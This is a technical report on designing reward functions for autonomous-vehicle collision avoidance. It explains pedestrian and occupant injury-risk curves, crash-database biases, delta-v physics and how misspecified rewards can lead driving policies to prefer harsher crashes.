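# Reward design for autonomous vehicle collision avoidance under imperfect injury-risk models

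## What a reward function does when a crash is near

An autonomous vehicle runs software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Many developers train part of that software by trial and error in simulation, using a reward function to score the driving. At each step, the function combines measurements of things the designers care about, such as progress along the route, smoothness and collisions, into one number. If the designers want the car to choose a mild crash over a severe one, that number has to depend on how badly each crash would hurt people. Simulators contain no real bodies, so engineers estimate the harm with an injury model, a set of formulas that give the probability of an injury from facts such as speed, direction and age. The formulas are approximations based on crash records and laboratory tests. Training reinforces whatever driving scores best,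 including driving that scores well only because a formula is wrong.

### One second before contact

*AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026) describes a ride through London in December 2025 in a sedan running software from Wayve, a British developer. A man stepped out from behind a parked car into the sedan's path, and the sedan braked to a halt. The discussion below uses a harder hypothetical case, in which the car is doing 50 km/h and the pedestrian appears 13.9 m ahead. The time to collision, meaning the seconds left before contact if neither changes speed or direction, is one second.

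Suppose also that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The car still reaches the pedestrian, at about 14 km/h, or about 33 km/h if the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act. The car could instead swerve sharply, which can shift it roughly 1.6 m sideways in the remaining 0.8 seconds. That may be enough to miss the pedestrian if they do not keep walking the same way and the space alongside is empty. The car can also brake and steer at the same time, but both use the same tyre grip, so braking harder leaves less grip for steering.

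Braking also carries risks. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its software could wrongly anticipate a collision and brake unnecessarily hard, which raises the risk that the vehicle behind will hit the robotaxi.

Sometimes braking is not enough. Zoox (2025) reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that a cyclist in San Francisco veered in front of one of its empty vehicles. The vehicle braked hard, and the company called contact unavoidable. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to that word in another case, in which a robotaxi injured a schoolchild. The models behind such claims begin when the person becomes visible and leave out whether the car should already have slowed down. The example's calculation supports the objection, since at 40 km/h the car stops about 4 m short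 of the pedestrian.

### Policy, reward and return

The learned or programmed rule that maps what the vehicle perceives to what it does is its policy. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through repeated interaction with an environment. The aim, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is to maximise the discounted total of the rewards at every time step. The usual name for that total is the return:

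return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1. γ controls how far ahead a crash can be and still affect what the car does now. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a crash penalty one second away keeps about 90% of its weight, a penalty ten seconds away keeps 37%, and a penalty a minute away keeps almost none. Slowing down beside a row of parked cars earns no immediate reward, so it is worthwhile only because a possible later crash penalty still counts, at reduced weight, when the car chooses its speed.

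A policy can't learn to handle near-crashes by hitting real people, so it trains in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a paper from Apple, reports a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, at a rate of 42 years of experience per hour on one eight-GPU machine. The simulation has to run in closed loop, so that each action changes what happens next. NVIDIA, which publishes open driving models, contrasts this with open-loop training, where engineers compare the model's output with recorded human driving and small errors don't compound.

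*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on one of NVIDIA's models, uses a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples several attempts at the same situation, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and adjusts the policy to make above-average attempts more likely. Only the differences in reward between attempts therefore affect the policy.

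Some vehicles rely instead on a planner, which generates candidate manoeuvres while driving, scores each with a cost function and picks the lowest-scoring one. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes such a system at Aurora, a self-driving truck company. It proposes and ranks behaviours many times per second, and it learns much of its ranking from expert human drivers. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so designers still have to decide, directly or through the data they use, how much worse a 40 km/h impact is than a 20 km/h one. Abouelazm and colleagues also say that the weaknesses they found in rewards extend to planners' objective functions.

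The two approaches differ in how engineers correct a bad weight. In a planner, they can change the weight in the cost function, which affects the next decision. A trained policy usually carries no reward function on board, so engineers have to retrain it to remove the weight's effects from the network's parameters.

### Avoiding a crash and reducing its severity

Collision avoidance prevents contact, while mitigation reduces the damage contact does, through a lower speed, a better angle or hitting something less fragile. In the example, braking from 50 to 14 km/h is mitigation, because the vehicle still makes contact but does much less damage.

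The simplest safety reward cannot reflect that gain, because it subtracts a fixed penalty if a collision occurs and nothing otherwise. Abouelazm and colleagues found this form in a dozen published works, and they point out that it penalises a minor low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. With a penalty of 10, the impacts at 14 km/h and 50 km/h both reduce the reward by 10.

Under GRPO, if every attempt in a group ends in a collision, the collision term is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group average removes it. The term then gives the policy no incentive to crash more gently. The other reward terms determine which attempts score higher, and some of them encourage harder crashes. For example, many rewards penalize abrupt changes in acceleration for comfort, so an attempt that brakes hard and still collides can score lower than one that barely brakes.

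The fixed penalty does train the vehicle to brake, because braking early prevents a crash in most conflicts. It fails when a crash is unavoidable or when the only choice left is what to hit.

### Putting a number on harm

The standard scale for ranking crashes is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), mainly by its threat to life. Bruises are graded 1, and a broken thigh bone is usually graded 3. A person's highest grade is their Maximum AIS (MAIS), and MAIS3+ means that their worst injury is graded 3 (serious) or higher.

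The crash variable that best predicts such injuries depends on who is at risk. For people inside vehicles, it is mostly delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity caused by the impact. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls delta-v one of the most important predictors of injury in vehicle-to-vehicle crashes. If a car at 50 km/h hits a stationary car of equal mass and the two move off together, each has a delta-v of 25 km/h.

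The car's delta-v is nearly useless for predicting a pedestrian's injuries. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 40 km/h slows by only about 1.6 km/h, or 1 mph. Waymo publishes the share of its collisions with a delta-v below 1 mph as a sign of how minor they were, but excludes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The exclusion is sensible because a potentially fatal impact could otherwise fall near the mildest category. The usual predictor for these vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle body around them, is impact speed, the vehicle's speed at first contact.

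An injury risk function estimates the probability of a MAIS3+ injury from delta-v or impact speed and facts such as age. The reward function still has to combine that probability with the chance that the crash happens. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, a paper on BMW's approach, that safety analysts often define risk as "expected harm". In its simplest form, this is the probability of each possible collision multiplied by its estimated injury, summed over collisions and people. The table applies this formula to the one-second conflict, with probabilities invented for illustration.

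| Manoeuvre | Possible collision | Chance of collision | Expected MAIS3+ casualties if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | Pedestrian at 14 km/h | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Swerve with light braking | Pedestrian at 45 km/h | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| Swerve with light braking | Oncoming car | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The expected number of seriously injured people is 0.018 for braking and 0.060 for swerving. Braking therefore has less than a third of the expected harm, even though it is three times as likely to result in contact. With a fixed penalty of 10 per collision, however, the expected penalty is 9 for braking and 3 for swerving, so the policy learns to swerve.

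The better answer still depends on the injury model being roughly right. If the true risk at 14 km/h were 0.07 instead of 0.02, perhaps because the pedestrian is very old, braking would come to 0.063 and the ranking would flip. The chance of collision is also an estimate. Werling and colleagues work through a simplified case in which three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if any two detect the person. The combined system then misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, but only if the sensors fail independently. If bad weather degraded two sensors at once, the true miss rate would be higher.

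### From a real injury to a training signal

Modelled injury is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the designers' goal of fewer and milder real injuries. Several conversions separate the two. The simulator produces crash variables, such as a pedestrian impact speed of 14 km/h. The injury risk function converts these into a probability of serious injury, here 0.02. A weight converts the probability into penalty points. At 500 points per serious injury, the penalty is 10 points for this crash and 125 for the one at 45 km/h. The training algorithm then adds the penalty to the comfort and progress terms, discounts them over time, compares the result with other attempts and produces the training signal that changes the policy.

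Each conversion can introduce errors, and the remedies differ. Impact speed does not show whether the pedestrian's head hits the bonnet or the much stiffer windscreen frame. Engineers fit the probability curve to past crashes, which may include few children or few vehicles of the present shape. The weight is a judgement about what matters, which crash data cannot settle. The last conversion can make accuracy in the others useless, because even a well-estimated penalty has no effect if another term outweighs it.

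Misspecification is a difference between the reward as written and the outcome its designers want. It can occur even with a perfect injury model. For example, a reward that counts only MAIS3+ injuries gives zero weight to a broken wrist, which usually rates a 2. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a cruder case from earlier work on driving rewards, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road and the reward penalizes the car for every moment it makes no progress. A long enough wait accumulates a larger penalty than a collision, so the car scores best by driving into the obstacle.

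### What developers have published

By late 2026 several companies had said that they train driving software with reinforcement learning. Waymo does so in its simulator, where the software receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions", according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An evaluation model called the Critic helps support this training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the Critic's criteria as safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking.

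Tesla uses reinforcement learning as one stage in training Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance product that requires an attentive human. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from June, attributes better handling of small animals partly to "adding rewards for better proactive safety". The notes do not give the size of those rewards. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European regulators, instead emphasizes a network that imitates good human driving and avoids collisions as an emergent property of that imitation.

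Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, trains its policy through self-play, in which simulated road users interact and learn from the results. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) reports billions of simulated hours overnight. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning, and a Mobileye job advertisement lists "reward design" among the duties. PlusAI (2026) also uses self-play, for trucks.

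These companies supplement the reward with safety checks. PlusAI screens candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck commits to one, Waymo runs a separate onboard validation layer, and Mobileye keeps safety-critical control under formal safety rules. Such checks can reject a plan that leads to a crash. In their descriptions, the companies do not say whether the checks can choose well when every available plan leads to one.

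The most explicit reward appears in NVIDIA's 2026 tutorial for developers who want to train its open models further. It gives 1 point per unit of progress, −10 for any collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small penalty for straying from a recorded trajectory. The collision term is severity-blind, so scraping a bumper and killing a pedestrian receive the same penalty. NVIDIA presents this as a deliberately simple first reward and tells developers to add terms for the failures they observe, so it is poor evidence of what any deployed robotaxi uses. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* confirms that the company's larger Alpamayo 2 Super model was also trained with reinforcement learning.

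Developers have published far more about severity in evaluation. *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, describes a model that Waymo researchers built to estimate vehicle occupants' risk of MAIS3+ and MAIS5+ injuries in all non-rollover crashes. The model excludes pedestrians and cyclists. The paper calls severity assessment vital to the design of automated driving, but the uses it names are evaluation and counterfactual simulation, which replays a real conflict with a model in place of one participant. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes Waymo's scenario tests, which include a serious-injury metric alongside a collision metric. BMW modelled injury risk when validating its traffic-jam system, which drives at up to 60 km/h.

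Zoox (2026) estimates how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, per injury of MAIS1 or higher, and per fatality, and releases new software only if the estimates meet its targets. The estimates count harm to anyone inside or outside the vehicle. The injury category covers both a bruise and a survivable brain injury, so a reward based on this metric could not rank those two crashes. Zoox considers a metric of severity and likelihood insufficient for rare conflicts and tests those separately. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methodology.

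Waymo has disclosed that it trains with rewards and that it has a MAIS3+ model, but not whether it uses the model to calculate the rewards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its software learned to prefer a 14 km/h impact to a 50 km/h one from an injury curve, a simple penalty on speed or human driving data. Zoox's framework describes a release test but no training reward. Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye have not disclosed how much progress or comfort one serious injury outweighs in training, or whether an injury to a pedestrian counts the same as an injury to a passenger.

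## Estimating injury risk from crash records

To build an injury risk function, an analyst usually collects real crashes in which investigators estimated the speed and doctors recorded the injuries, then fits a curve to them. The statistics are routine, but the records are much less tidy, and published curves differ largely because their datasets include different crashes.

### Fitting the curve

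A German curve for pedestrian deaths, which some reward designers later adopted, illustrates the process. Rosén and Sander describe the sample behind it in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*. They used crashes from 1999 to 2007 in which the front of a passenger car hit someone aged 15 or over, and excluded people who were already lying on the road, which left 490 crashes and 36 deaths.

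The outcome has to be a yes-or-no event, and the choice of event can change the curve considerably. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted three curves to the same 202 crashes. The risk reached 50% at 35 km/h for a moderate injury or worse, at 49 km/h for a serious injury or worse, and at 68 km/h for death. Death is the easiest outcome to record, but it is rare, so a death curve is based on few cases. Some analysts use hospital records instead. In a Bosch paper, *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues (2025) count an injury as severe if the person stayed in hospital as an inpatient. This differs from MAIS3+, so a designer who takes the cyclist curve from one paper and the occupant curve from another needs to check what each one predicts.

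Next comes the impact speed, which investigators usually have to work out afterwards. For about 85% of the pedestrian crashes in the German data, they use the distance d the car travelled while braking after the impact and its estimated deceleration a:

v = √(2ad)

A car that braked to a stop over 10 m at 7 m/s² was initially travelling at 11.8 m/s, or about 43 km/h. The calculated speed is proportional to the square root of the braking distance, so a 10% error in the distance changes the speed by only about 5%. Where there are no brake marks, investigators may use the distance the car threw the pedestrian, and in fewer than 5% of cases they rely mainly on witnesses. Rosén and Sander estimate the typical random error at about 15% of the true speed.

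If investigators consistently overestimate speed, the injury-risk curve shifts to the right and every impact looks safer than it is. Random errors flatten the curve instead, which makes slow impacts look more dangerous than they are and fast ones less dangerous. To measure this flattening, Rosén and Sander added extra random error to the recorded speeds, refitted the curve, tracked how its coefficients changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the curve without any error. They found that the curve was fairly insensitive to random error.

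A skewed sample can badly distort an estimate of injury risk. Suppose that cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 30 km/h and 15 of them die, a true risk of 1.5%. If a database includes every death but only one survivor in ten, it holds 15 deaths and about 98 survivors, and the risk appears to be 13%. Weighting the cases corrects this, here by counting each death as one-tenth of a case. Real samples can be this skewed by design. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (Martin and Wu, 2018) used every fatal crash in France in 2011 but only one in twenty of the year's road injuries, and weighted the data accordingly.

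To find the right weights, analysts need to know how severe crashes are in the whole population. Monfort and Mueller divided each injury level's share of pedestrian crashes nationally by its share of crashes in their sample. Rosén and Sander also used national statistics.

Rosén, Stigson and Sander, in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every paper written before 2000 used, without correction, data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries. Estimates of the risk of death at 50 km/h in those papers range from 40% to 90%, compared with about 8% on Rosén and Sander's weighted curve.

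The curve itself is usually a logistic regression, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bv)))

Software picks the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. In practice, it maximises this sum over all the crashes:

Σ w × [y ln P(v) + (1 − y) ln(1 − P(v))]

Here y is 1 if the pedestrian died and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the case. For the German sample, the estimates were a = −6.9 and b = 0.09, with v in km/h. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by about 1.09, and each extra 10 km/h by about 2.5.

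In the formula, oversampling deaths by a factor of ten relative to survivors adds ln 10, or 2.3, to a and leaves b unchanged. The apparent risk at 50 km/h rises from 8.3% to 48%, which is within the range that the old literature reported. The ratio between the risks at 50 and 30 km/h also falls, from 5.6 to 3.6, which matters for any system that has to compare a likely slow impact with an unlikely fast one.

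Finally, the analyst reports uncertainty, normally as a 95% confidence interval. Monfort and Mueller found that each extra 1 km/h multiplies the odds of a serious or fatal injury by 1.10, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.13. This narrow interval widens as the effect compounds over larger speed increases, so an extra 20 km/h could multiply the odds by about 4 to 12.

These intervals account for random sampling error but not for bias in the sample. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the near-zero standard deviation of their cyclist curve as a sign of good fit, but a curve fitted to an unrepresentative set of crashes can have an equally small standard deviation.

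Narrow intervals do not make a curve reliable outside the range of its data. In *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, Wang (2022) fitted a separate curve for each injury level for NHTSA. The sample contained few severe rear-end crashes. Above a delta-v of about 54 mph, the rear-end formulas give a higher chance of at least a moderate injury than of any injury, which is impossible. Subtracting one curve from the next to get the risk of each separate level then produces negative probabilities. Wang reset these to zero and adjusted the rest.

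### The databases and who is missing from them

No single database has good speeds, good medical records and every kind of road user. The table lists the main ones.

| Database | Crashes covered | Injury record | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASS-CDS (US, until 2015) | Police-reported crashes with a towed passenger vehicle | Medical (AIS) | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; crashes without a tow; in 2010–2015, injuries in vehicles more than 10 years old |
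| CISS (US, successor to NASS-CDS) | Police-reported crashes with a towed passenger vehicle | Medical (AIS) | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; crashes without a tow |
| CRSS (US) | A sample of police-reported crashes of all motor vehicle types | Police code | Unreported crashes; medical grades; reconstructed speeds |
| FARS (US) | All road deaths | Death | Crashes that everyone survived |
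| GIDAS (Germany) | Injury crashes investigated around Dresden and Hanover | Medical (AIS) | Crashes without injury; the large pickups and SUVs common in the US |

The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) is the main US source of injury data on people inside cars. NHTSA collects its cases at 32 sites and weights them to represent the whole country. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2022 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2023) estimates that 2.6 million police-reported crashes that year led to a passenger vehicle being towed. About 3% of them caused a serious injury or worse. The tow requirement skews the sample towards more severe crashes, so an injury-risk curve fitted to data from CISS or its predecessor may not suit the low-speed collisions that make up much of a robotaxi's record.

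A car that hits a pedestrian can often drive away, so a database of crashes in which a vehicle was towed is little use for studying pedestrian injuries. The largest US pedestrian study with medical outcomes covered 549 crashes and ended in 1998. Monfort and Mueller instead combined data from a Michigan database and a small federal project, which gave them 202 crashes.

NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) includes pedestrians because it samples police reports on crashes with any type of motor vehicle. Its weakness is its injury data, which police officers record using the five-letter KABCO code: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a minor one, C for a possible one and O for none. Officers at the roadside can see a bloody scalp wound but not a ruptured spleen. The definition of an A injury has also changed in some states, which used to define it as "incapacitating".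 The federal government required all states to adopt a common definition by April 2019.

NHTSA's *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators* (2023) lets analysts convert police injury codes into medical severity grades for a whole population, though not reliably for any one person. Monfort and Mueller used this method to calculate their weights. Their own cases had medical records, but police misjudgements could still have affected the curve through the national totals.

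Police records miss many crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Underreporting is worse for people outside cars. *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions* (Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano) collects estimates from around the world of the share of reportable crashes that have a police report: 44–75% for pedestrians, 7–46% for cyclists and less than 20% for motorcyclists.

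Mild crashes are the most likely to go unreported, which has the same effect as oversampling severe ones. If the true risk of serious injury is 5%, and police learn of every serious case but only half of the rest, the risk estimated from police records is about 9.5%. Weighting a sample to match police statistics does not fix this, because those statistics omit the same unreported crashes.

Campolettano and colleagues at Waymo expected dashcams in New York City to record more collisions per mile than the police did. The dashcams recorded about twice as many collisions involving motorcyclists (0.36 per million miles, against 0.17 in police records) and about the same number involving cyclists, but far fewer involving pedestrians (0.27 against 0.90). They suggest that drivers with dashcams may drive differently and in different places from other New Yorkers, and that the detection system may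 have missed some collisions. Dashcam data therefore have their own selection problem, and nobody has yet measured its size.

### Delta-v when the cars have different masses

Databases of car crashes use delta-v as their main measure of severity. It follows from conservation of momentum, as Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, set out. Suppose that two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ are travelling along the same line at v₁ and v₂, and that they stick together when they collide. Their total momentum stays the same, so their shared velocity afterwards is

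v′ = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Subtracting each car's original velocity gives the two delta-vs:

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × |v₁ − v₂|

Δv₂ = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂) × |v₁ − v₂|

Each car's delta-v is the closing speed multiplied by the *other* car's share of the total mass. Suppose a 2,400 kg SUV travelling at 60 km/h hits a stationary 1,200 kg hatchback. They move off together at 40 km/h, so the SUV's delta-v is 20 km/h and the hatchback's is 40 km/h. A head-on crash with each car travelling at 30 km/h gives the same delta-vs, because the closing speed is still 60 km/h.

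The risk is much more lopsided than the delta-vs. Wang's curve for all crashes, with D as the delta-v in mph, is

P(MAIS3+) = 1 / (1 + exp(6.954 − 0.1637D))

The injury-risk model gives a risk of 0.7% for an occupant of the SUV and 5.3% for an occupant of the hatchback. The hatchback's delta-v is twice the SUV's, but the risk to its occupant is about seven times as high. If the autonomous vehicle were the SUV, a reward based only on that vehicle's delta-v would miss most of the harm in this crash. Wieberneit and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a 20-tonne truck and a 200 kg motorcycle collide at a closing speed of 36 km/h. The truck's delta-v is about 0.4 km/h and the motorcycle's is nearly 36 km/h.

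The derivation ignores the slight rebound of real cars, which raises both delta-vs by a tenth if the cars separate at a tenth of the closing speed. It also greatly overestimates the momentum exchanged in a glancing blow, where the cars slide past each other. The delta-vs in the crash databases are estimates too. Those in NASS-CDS came from a reconstruction program, and Wang notes that they may vary more for sideswipes and for impacts with narrow objects.

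### Two older death curves

*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) builds its training reward from two existing fatality-risk curves, one for pedestrians and one for car occupants. Both are short formulas that are easy to code, which is probably part of their appeal.

The pedestrian curve is Rosén and Sander's:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v)), with v in km/h

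The curve gives a fatality risk of 1.5% at 30 km/h and 8.3% at 50 km/h. Porav and Newman describe the source as data on 2,127 pedestrians, but the curve was fitted only to the 490 who met the selection rules, 36 of whom died.

The table compares it with three other curves. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) used US crashes, weighted to correct for the oversampling of severe cases. Lubbe and colleagues produced the later German curve, and its figures come from a version averaged over the ages of US pedestrians.

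| Curve | Crashes | Speed at 10% risk of death | Speed at 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tefft | US, 1994–1998 | 39 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 1999–2007 | 52 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Lubbe and colleagues | Germany, 1999–2020 | 55 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | US, 2015–2022 | 50 km/h | 68 km/h |

The German curves agree well with each other, and the older pedestrian formula still fits the kind of car it describes, but it fits US traffic less well. Monfort and Mueller attribute the poorer fit largely to the shape of American vehicles. SUVs grew from 30% to 57% of registered US passenger vehicles between 2010 and 2023, while cars made up 87% of the later German sample. A tall, blunt front hits an adult in the torso and tends to throw them forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

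Monfort and Mueller therefore included the height of the bonnet's leading edge in their model. At 24 km/h, the height makes little difference to the risk of serious or fatal injury, which is about 9% for the median car and 11% for the median pickup. At 56 km/h, the risks are 52% and 91%. With the height set to that of an ordinary car, the US curve roughly matches the German one. The pickup figures are somewhat uncertain because the sample included only 18 pickups. The sample also excluded everyone under 16, because a bonnet that strikes an adult's hip may strike a child's head.

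Their formula gives more realistic numbers for the earlier choice between braking, with a 0.90 chance of a collision at 14 km/h, and swerving, with a 0.20 chance of one at 45 km/h. For a 42-year-old, the average age in the sample, and a vehicle of average height, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 4% at 14 km/h and 44% at 45 km/h. For an 80-year-old, the risks are 12% and 70%. Braking has the lower expected harm at both ages.

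The occupant curve is a rule of thumb that Hans Joksch published in 1993:

P = (Δv / 71)⁴, with Δv in mph

Joksch fitted the curve to driver deaths in US crashes from 1980 to 1986. Delta-v was missing for many cases. When Joksch estimated the missing values, the curve kept its shape but moved down, which suggests that the crashes with a known delta-v were deadlier than the rest. Few cars of that generation had airbags.

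| Delta-v | Joksch, risk of death | Wang, risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 30 mph | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 40 mph | 10% | 7% |
| 50 mph | 25% | 28% |

Wang's newer curve, from crashes between 2010 and 2015, gives about half the risk of Joksch's at 20 and 30 mph. The curves cross somewhere below 50 mph. Better cars are a natural explanation for the improvement at lower speeds, but the studies also differ in method. Joksch counted drivers, while Wang counted all occupants and excluded the many cases with a missing delta-v or injury grade. At the highest speeds, both curves are based on few crashes.

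Joksch's rule of thumb is easy to misuse. It models the risk of death based on road crashes, but Porav and Newman introduce it as a model of *severe injury* based on crash tests, and then as a model of fatal injury. The difference is large. At 30 mph, Wang's curve puts the risk of a MAIS3+ injury at about 11%, while Joksch's formula puts the risk of death at 3.2%. The formula also requires delta-v in mph. Porav and Newman correctly convert from km/h, but a programmer who forgot to would inflate every risk by a factor of 6.7, so that a delta-v of 50 km/h would give 25% instead of 3.7%. Above 71 mph the formula gives risks over 100%, so the code has to cap them.

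### One occupant model for all directions

Injury risk also depends on where a car is hit, which delta-v does not measure. In Wang's curves, the risk of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 1% at a delta-v of 24 km/h in frontal crashes and 31 km/h in rear-end crashes. In side impacts, risk also varies along the length of the car. Zimmermann and colleagues found that when one car hits the middle third of another at 60 km/h, the people in the struck car have about a 30% chance of a severe or fatal injury, compared with less than 20% when the impact is to the front or rear third. The estimate for the middle third comes from only 196 crashes.

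Analysts traditionally fit a separate injury-risk curve for each crash direction and seat. This is awkward for a system that compares many slightly different crashes, because the estimated risk can jump when a small change in angle moves a crash into another category. An optimiser could then choose a particular angle only because of where the category boundary lies.

McMurry and colleagues replaced the separate curves with continuous risk surfaces that cover every direction in the horizontal plane. They combined NASS-CDS data from 2001–2015 with CISS data from 2017–2019 and accounted for vehicle and occupant characteristics. They report that the results can be comparable to those of models built for a single crash type, such as frontal impacts. This is encouraging because a model covering all directions could easily have performed worse on each crash type.

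The sample includes only adults in vehicles from model year 2002 or later that were less than ten years old when they crashed. This keeps 1980s cars out of the estimates, but it leaves the model without evidence on child passengers or on people in old cars, who are often in the other vehicle in a collision. The sample also excludes rollovers, which limits the model's usefulness for judging a violent swerve.

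Missing data complicates both fitting an injury-risk model and using it. Many database records lack delta-v or another field, and deleting those records can bias the result if their crashes were milder or more severe than the rest. McMurry and colleagues discuss imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values based on the rest of the record. When the model is used, an autonomous vehicle about to crash can estimate angles and speeds, but it generally can't tell how old the other driver is or whether they are wearing a seat belt. A common solution is to average the risk over a typical population, although an average that is about right over many crashes will be wrong for most of the individuals in them.

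### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

Waymo needed equivalent models for people outside vehicles. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* explains that no one currently investigates US pedestrian collisions systematically, so the researchers used GIDAS cases from 1999 to 2021 instead. They fitted separate curves for passenger vehicles and for trucks and buses, at four levels of severity. The predictors include the collision speed, the pedestrian's age, sex, and height relative to the bumper, and whether the vehicle was braking or accelerating before the impact.

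A companion model for cyclists includes children and covers most crash directions, whereas earlier curves concentrated on frontal impacts. Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, in *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, also covered multiple crash directions for motorcyclists in collisions with passenger vehicles. For both groups, the researchers found that a contact away from the vehicle's front is equivalent to a frontal contact at about 30% lower speed, so a side contact at 15 mph counts as a frontal one at about 10.5 mph.

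Waymo then applied models of this kind to US streets. In *Baseline vulnerable road user injury risk*, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The dashcam company Nexar had recorded the collisions in six large US cities over 500 million miles of driving. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* calls this the largest dataset of its kind in the country and reports that injury risk differed between the three groups and depended on whether the vehicle was turning or going straight.

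Dashcam footage doesn't show what injuries were diagnosed, so researchers worked out the speeds and geometry of the collisions from the video and sensors, then used the German models to estimate the injury risk. The study therefore shows how often US drivers hit people in various ways, and how harmful those impacts would be if the German models are right. It can't show whether the models are right for American vehicles. It also includes few fast impacts. In Nexar's New York footage, half of the collisions with pedestrians happened at about 5 mph or less, and the fastest was at 22 mph.

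The German data are weakest at low speeds. GIDAS contains only crashes in which someone suffered at least a slight injury. Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano, in *Characterising vulnerable road user evasive manoeuvring in real-world crashes*, point out that people often reduce or prevent their injuries by dodging or bracing. Contacts that injure no one never enter an injury database, so curves based on the remaining cases can overestimate risk, particularly for mild impacts. For example, two pedestrians may be hit in the same way at 8 mph, but only the one who falls and is injured is recorded. Weighting can't correct this because the database has no uninjured cases to weight.

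An earlier dashcam study shows the size of the problem. Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, examined 42 pedestrian collisions in Los Angeles, more than half of them below 10 mph. They used Lubbe and colleagues' German curves, including this one for a moderate injury or worse:

P(AIS2+) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.824 − 0.060v)), with v in km/h

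The formula gives a 14% chance of at least a moderate injury even at a speed of zero. The study estimated about 14 such injuries across the 42 collisions, and the same curve would have predicted about 6 if every car had been standing still. The paper acknowledges that leaving out uninjured pedestrians raises the low end of the curve. For serious injuries, the risk at zero speed is only 1.4%.

This can change which manoeuvre looks best. The moderate-injury curve gives a risk of 27% for a collision at 14 km/h after braking and 71% for one at 45 km/h after swerving. Multiplying these risks by the chances of a collision gives 0.24 expected injuries to the pedestrian for braking and 0.14 for swerving, so swerving looks better, even though the serious-injury curves favour braking. If the true risk at 14 km/h is below about 16%, swerving looks better only because GIDAS has no record of uninjured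 pedestrians.

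## Using biomechanical tests where crash records are thin

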